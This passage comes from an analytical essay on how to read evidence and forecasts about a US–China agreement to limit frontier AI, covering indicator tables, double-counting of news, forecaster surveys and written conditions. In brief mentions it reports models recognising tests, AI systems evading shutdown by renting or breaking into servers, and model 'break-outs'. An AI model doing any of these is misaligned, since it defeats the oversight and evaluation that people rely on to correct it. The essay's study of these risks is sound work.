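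| Monitoring tested between rival states | No public test; the best sensor test covered one chip | Kimpson | Governments should fund a trial | Enforcement is unproven |
| AI chips without a named owner | 4.5 million of 20.2 million | Epoch AI | Most chips are already traceable | Enough are missing for a secret project |
| US–China incident channel | Announced; staffing still unstated in mid-November | EconoTimes | Rivals can start to cooperate | Cheap talk |
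| Binding US law on frontier AI | Three main proposals, none passed | Transformer | Washington could bind its companies | Washington still puts its lead first |
| Misbehaviour in tests | Much lower in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor | OpenAI | Models increasingly recognise tests | Engineering is working |
| Speed of AI progress at Anthropic | About twice the pace before October 2025 | METR | Self-improvement may be near | Obstacles outside the laboratory remain |
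| Lag of the best open-weight model | About three months | Raschka | Act while the followers are few | Too late to contain AI |
| Government testing of models | The American centre is not publishing | Transformer | Testers need legal powers | Politicians overrule their own experts |
| Survey respondents who credit AI with some profit | 37% | McKinsey | A pause would cost little | Most of the gains are still to come |

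Each side has an explanation for every row, so the present figures alone will change few minds. They would be more useful if each side named a future figure that would count against its position. For example, supporters of a quick agreement could accept that a two-year lag would make one less urgent. Opponents who think AI is already impossible to contain could accept that the same lag would make an agreement among a few states more practical.

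### Counting the same news twice

Several indicators may change for the same reason, and people who treat them as separate evidence will become too confident. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the claim that the United States and China will agree on binding limits by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three independent events then occur, each twice as likely if the claim is true:

1/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/9, or a probability of 47%

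If the reader has instead seen three reports of one event, only the first should count:

1/9 × 2 = 2/9, or a probability of 18%

The incident channel shows how easily one agreement can be mistaken for several. American officials announced it before September's summit, as Kelly and colleagues noted, and both governments announced it afterwards. ABC News and many other outlets also reported it, so a reader could come across the same agreement five times in a week.

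Most real evidence falls between these extremes. A second report can add a little if it makes a mistake less likely, as a Chinese text matching the American account of the Shenzhen understanding would have done. If the second signal multiplied the odds by only 1.3 once the reader knew the first, and the third by 1.1, the reader's estimate would end at 24%. Before adding an indicator to a list, it is useful to ask how much the indicator would surprise someone who had already seen the others.

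### What forecasters have learned about the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, made the most direct attempt to find questions that would settle the dispute over AI's dangers. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Most of the unworried group were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. For eight weeks, the participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation could not recover.

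The worried group's median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the unworried group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether the evaluators now known as METR would find that AI systems could act on their own in dangerous ways, such as avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

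Even that question was ambiguous, because an AI system might avoid a shutdown by renting servers from several companies or by breaking into private ones, which is much harder.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The unworried group expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years, with the unworried group giving a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm in that time and the worried group giving 40%.

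These 22 people are a small sample, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly. Their forecasts were about catastrophe, not the success of a treaty. Questions about inspections or government conduct might narrow disagreements about an agreement sooner, because their answers do not depend on machines that nobody has built. Other collaborations between opponents have had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scientists who had taken part in one reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

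One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. Following a well-informed colleague is reasonable, but if everyone does so, agreement based on one person's discovery can look like many independent judgements.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed the same panel of experts and superforecasters repeatedly to see whether their views change. They have changed slowly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. AI advanced faster than their views changed. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person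 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours.

### Forecasts of an agreement

In 2026, 144 forecasters on the platform Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. This forecast may not reflect the autumn's summits. The low probability is consistent with Scher and colleagues' concession that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement they propose. Metaculus forecasters considered a weaker outcome more likely, giving a 35% chance that at least three G7 countries would join a new international organization focused on AI safety before 2029.

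Small changes in a question's wording can affect a forecast as much as news does. In older forecasts, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance that the United States and China would have *signed* such a treaty by 2030. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave a 20% chance that they would be *party* to one, which later fell to 16%. Part of the difference is reasonable, because a country can sign a treaty without being bound by it, as the United States has done with the Council of Europe's AI convention. The rest may come from different people answering on different days. A headline about "the odds of an AI treaty" could honestly use any of these figures.

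Such forecasts are usually worth consulting. A study of about a million resolved questions found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026)). Forecasts of AI progress have been less reliable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy*, superforecasters and specialists did equally well on 38 questions from an earlier tournament, and both groups underestimated AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems that year, and that AI solved one within months. One 5% event proves little, since such events should happen one time in 20, but most of the misses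 have been underestimates.

*AI 2027* has missed in the other direction. In early 2026, its team found that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the most important measure, how much AI speeds up its own development, was at only 17%. The team replied that this figure was low mainly because they had overestimated AI's contribution at the start, and that the contribution had since grown about as fast as they expected. They added that AI companies' revenue had exceeded their prediction. The 65% is an average of very different measures, graded by people with a reputation at stake. Another grader could reach a different figure by weighting the measures differently.

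General forecasters have predicted slower AI progress than has occurred, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress, so an estimate between them may be the safest guess for the next few years. That estimate would not show which side is right about what follows. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects some evidence on that question before AI can match top humans at nearly everything, but he worries that it will not be obvious enough to change people's minds.

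Better measures could help. The two camps promised some in their joint essay in Asterisk, but a year later, as of 5 December 2026, they do not appear to have published them. Kapoor's new nonprofit may produce some.

### AI forecasters and the effect of a treaty

AI systems can now forecast too, and they can answer hundreds of questions whenever the news changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard that combines the estimates of four leading models. In September, the models put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050 at 6%, compared with 2% from the institute's human experts. The individual models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. All four models came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so they may share mistakes and should not count as four independent forecasts. Nobody can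 check the 2050 forecast for decades, but a sudden change in it could prompt people to find out why.

Policymakers would most like to know whether a treaty would reduce the danger, but comparing forecasts of the chance of disaster with and without one could mislead them. Governments are more likely to sign a treaty after a frightening event, which may itself be a sign that AI is dangerous. Disasters could then be more common in the futures with a treaty, even if the treaty prevented many of them.

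Alexander explains that forecasters can reduce this problem by holding other causes fixed, for example by comparing futures with the same earlier accidents. The institute is testing whether AI systems can do this in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. Until researchers show that such methods work, a forecast of disaster "if a treaty is signed" should not count as an estimate of the treaty's effect.

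### What indicators can miss

Secrecy makes some of the most important indicators hard to measure. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question about whether anyone will train a model before June 2027 using at least 10²⁷ operations, the cap in two published proposals. According to its background note, developers often don't disclose these figures, so whoever resolves the question might have to rely on outsiders' estimates.

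When so much is hidden, a range can reflect the uncertainty better than a single probability. CSET gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Similarly, an inspector could report the number of hidden chips that the evidence confirms and the number that it cannot rule out.

Rare events are hard to learn from because both sides usually expect them not to happen. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which implies only about a 16% chance by that year. Suppose the event is 30% likely by 2031 if supporters are right about the danger and 10% likely if they are wrong. A reader who gave supporters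 a 30% chance of being right should raise that to 56% if the event happens, but lower it only to 25% if it doesn't.

An indicator's meaning can also change while its name stays the same, or the reverse. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* recounts renamings that would have lowered a count of bodies with "AI safety" in their names in 2025, even if every laboratory had carried on as before. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* relayed reports that OpenAI had stopped training its frontier models on the live internet. That should make break-outs rarer whether or not the models' aims improve, so a fall in such incidents would now be weaker evidence of better alignment.

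Forecasts can also affect the events they describe. An official who sees a 9% chance of an agreement may decide that it isn't worth working on, which makes it even less likely. If a forecast that disaster is likely frightens governments into preventing it, the forecasters will appear to have been wrong. They can avoid this by publishing separate estimates for what will happen if governments act and if they don't.

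### Writing conditions down beforehand

After an event, almost anyone can find a reason it supports what they already believed. A condition written beforehand makes this harder, especially if it includes probabilities. Here is what a supporter and an opponent might write about whether rival states could enforce a cap on AI training, using the question about inspections. The figures are invented.

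| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief now that a cap is enforceable | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that inspectors enter by the end of 2027 | 40% | 15% |
| Belief if they do | 75% | 50% |
| Belief if they don't | 50% | 15% |

Neither person could choose the last figure freely. Because today's belief must equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by their odds, a supporter who would go up to 75% after a visit has to come down to 50% without one:

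(60% − 0.4 × 75%) ÷ 0.6 = 50%

This catches people who expect good news to strengthen their case but plan to ignore bad news. It also shows whether the question is worth asking. The gap between these two people is now 40 points and would shrink to 25 if the inspectors entered and about 35 if they did not. These reductions are a much larger share of their disagreement than the 5% in the 2023 collaboration, but only because the invented figures assume both people care a great deal about inspections.

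A written condition also needs a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully" outperform trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The prediction has held so far, but it could be disputed within a year because nobody has said how large an AI lead would be meaningful. The two sides could agree on a figure now, perhaps a lead of five points in two successive contests, while neither knows which side it would favour.

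Publishing the conditions early also gives other people time to find mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed that it had misdescribed a question in which panel members predicted one another's judgements.

Governments have less experience than forecasters in setting specific criteria in advance. Finke reviewed major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, the ozone layer and the climate, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. He recommends that an AI treaty run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. He would let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

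That would let the organisation use knowledge that nobody has yet, but it would also postpone the most contested decision until companies and governments had more to gain from a particular answer. Negotiators could reduce this danger by settling in the original text who will judge the conditions, how the judges will vote and which surveys or tests they must consider, leaving only the thresholds for later.
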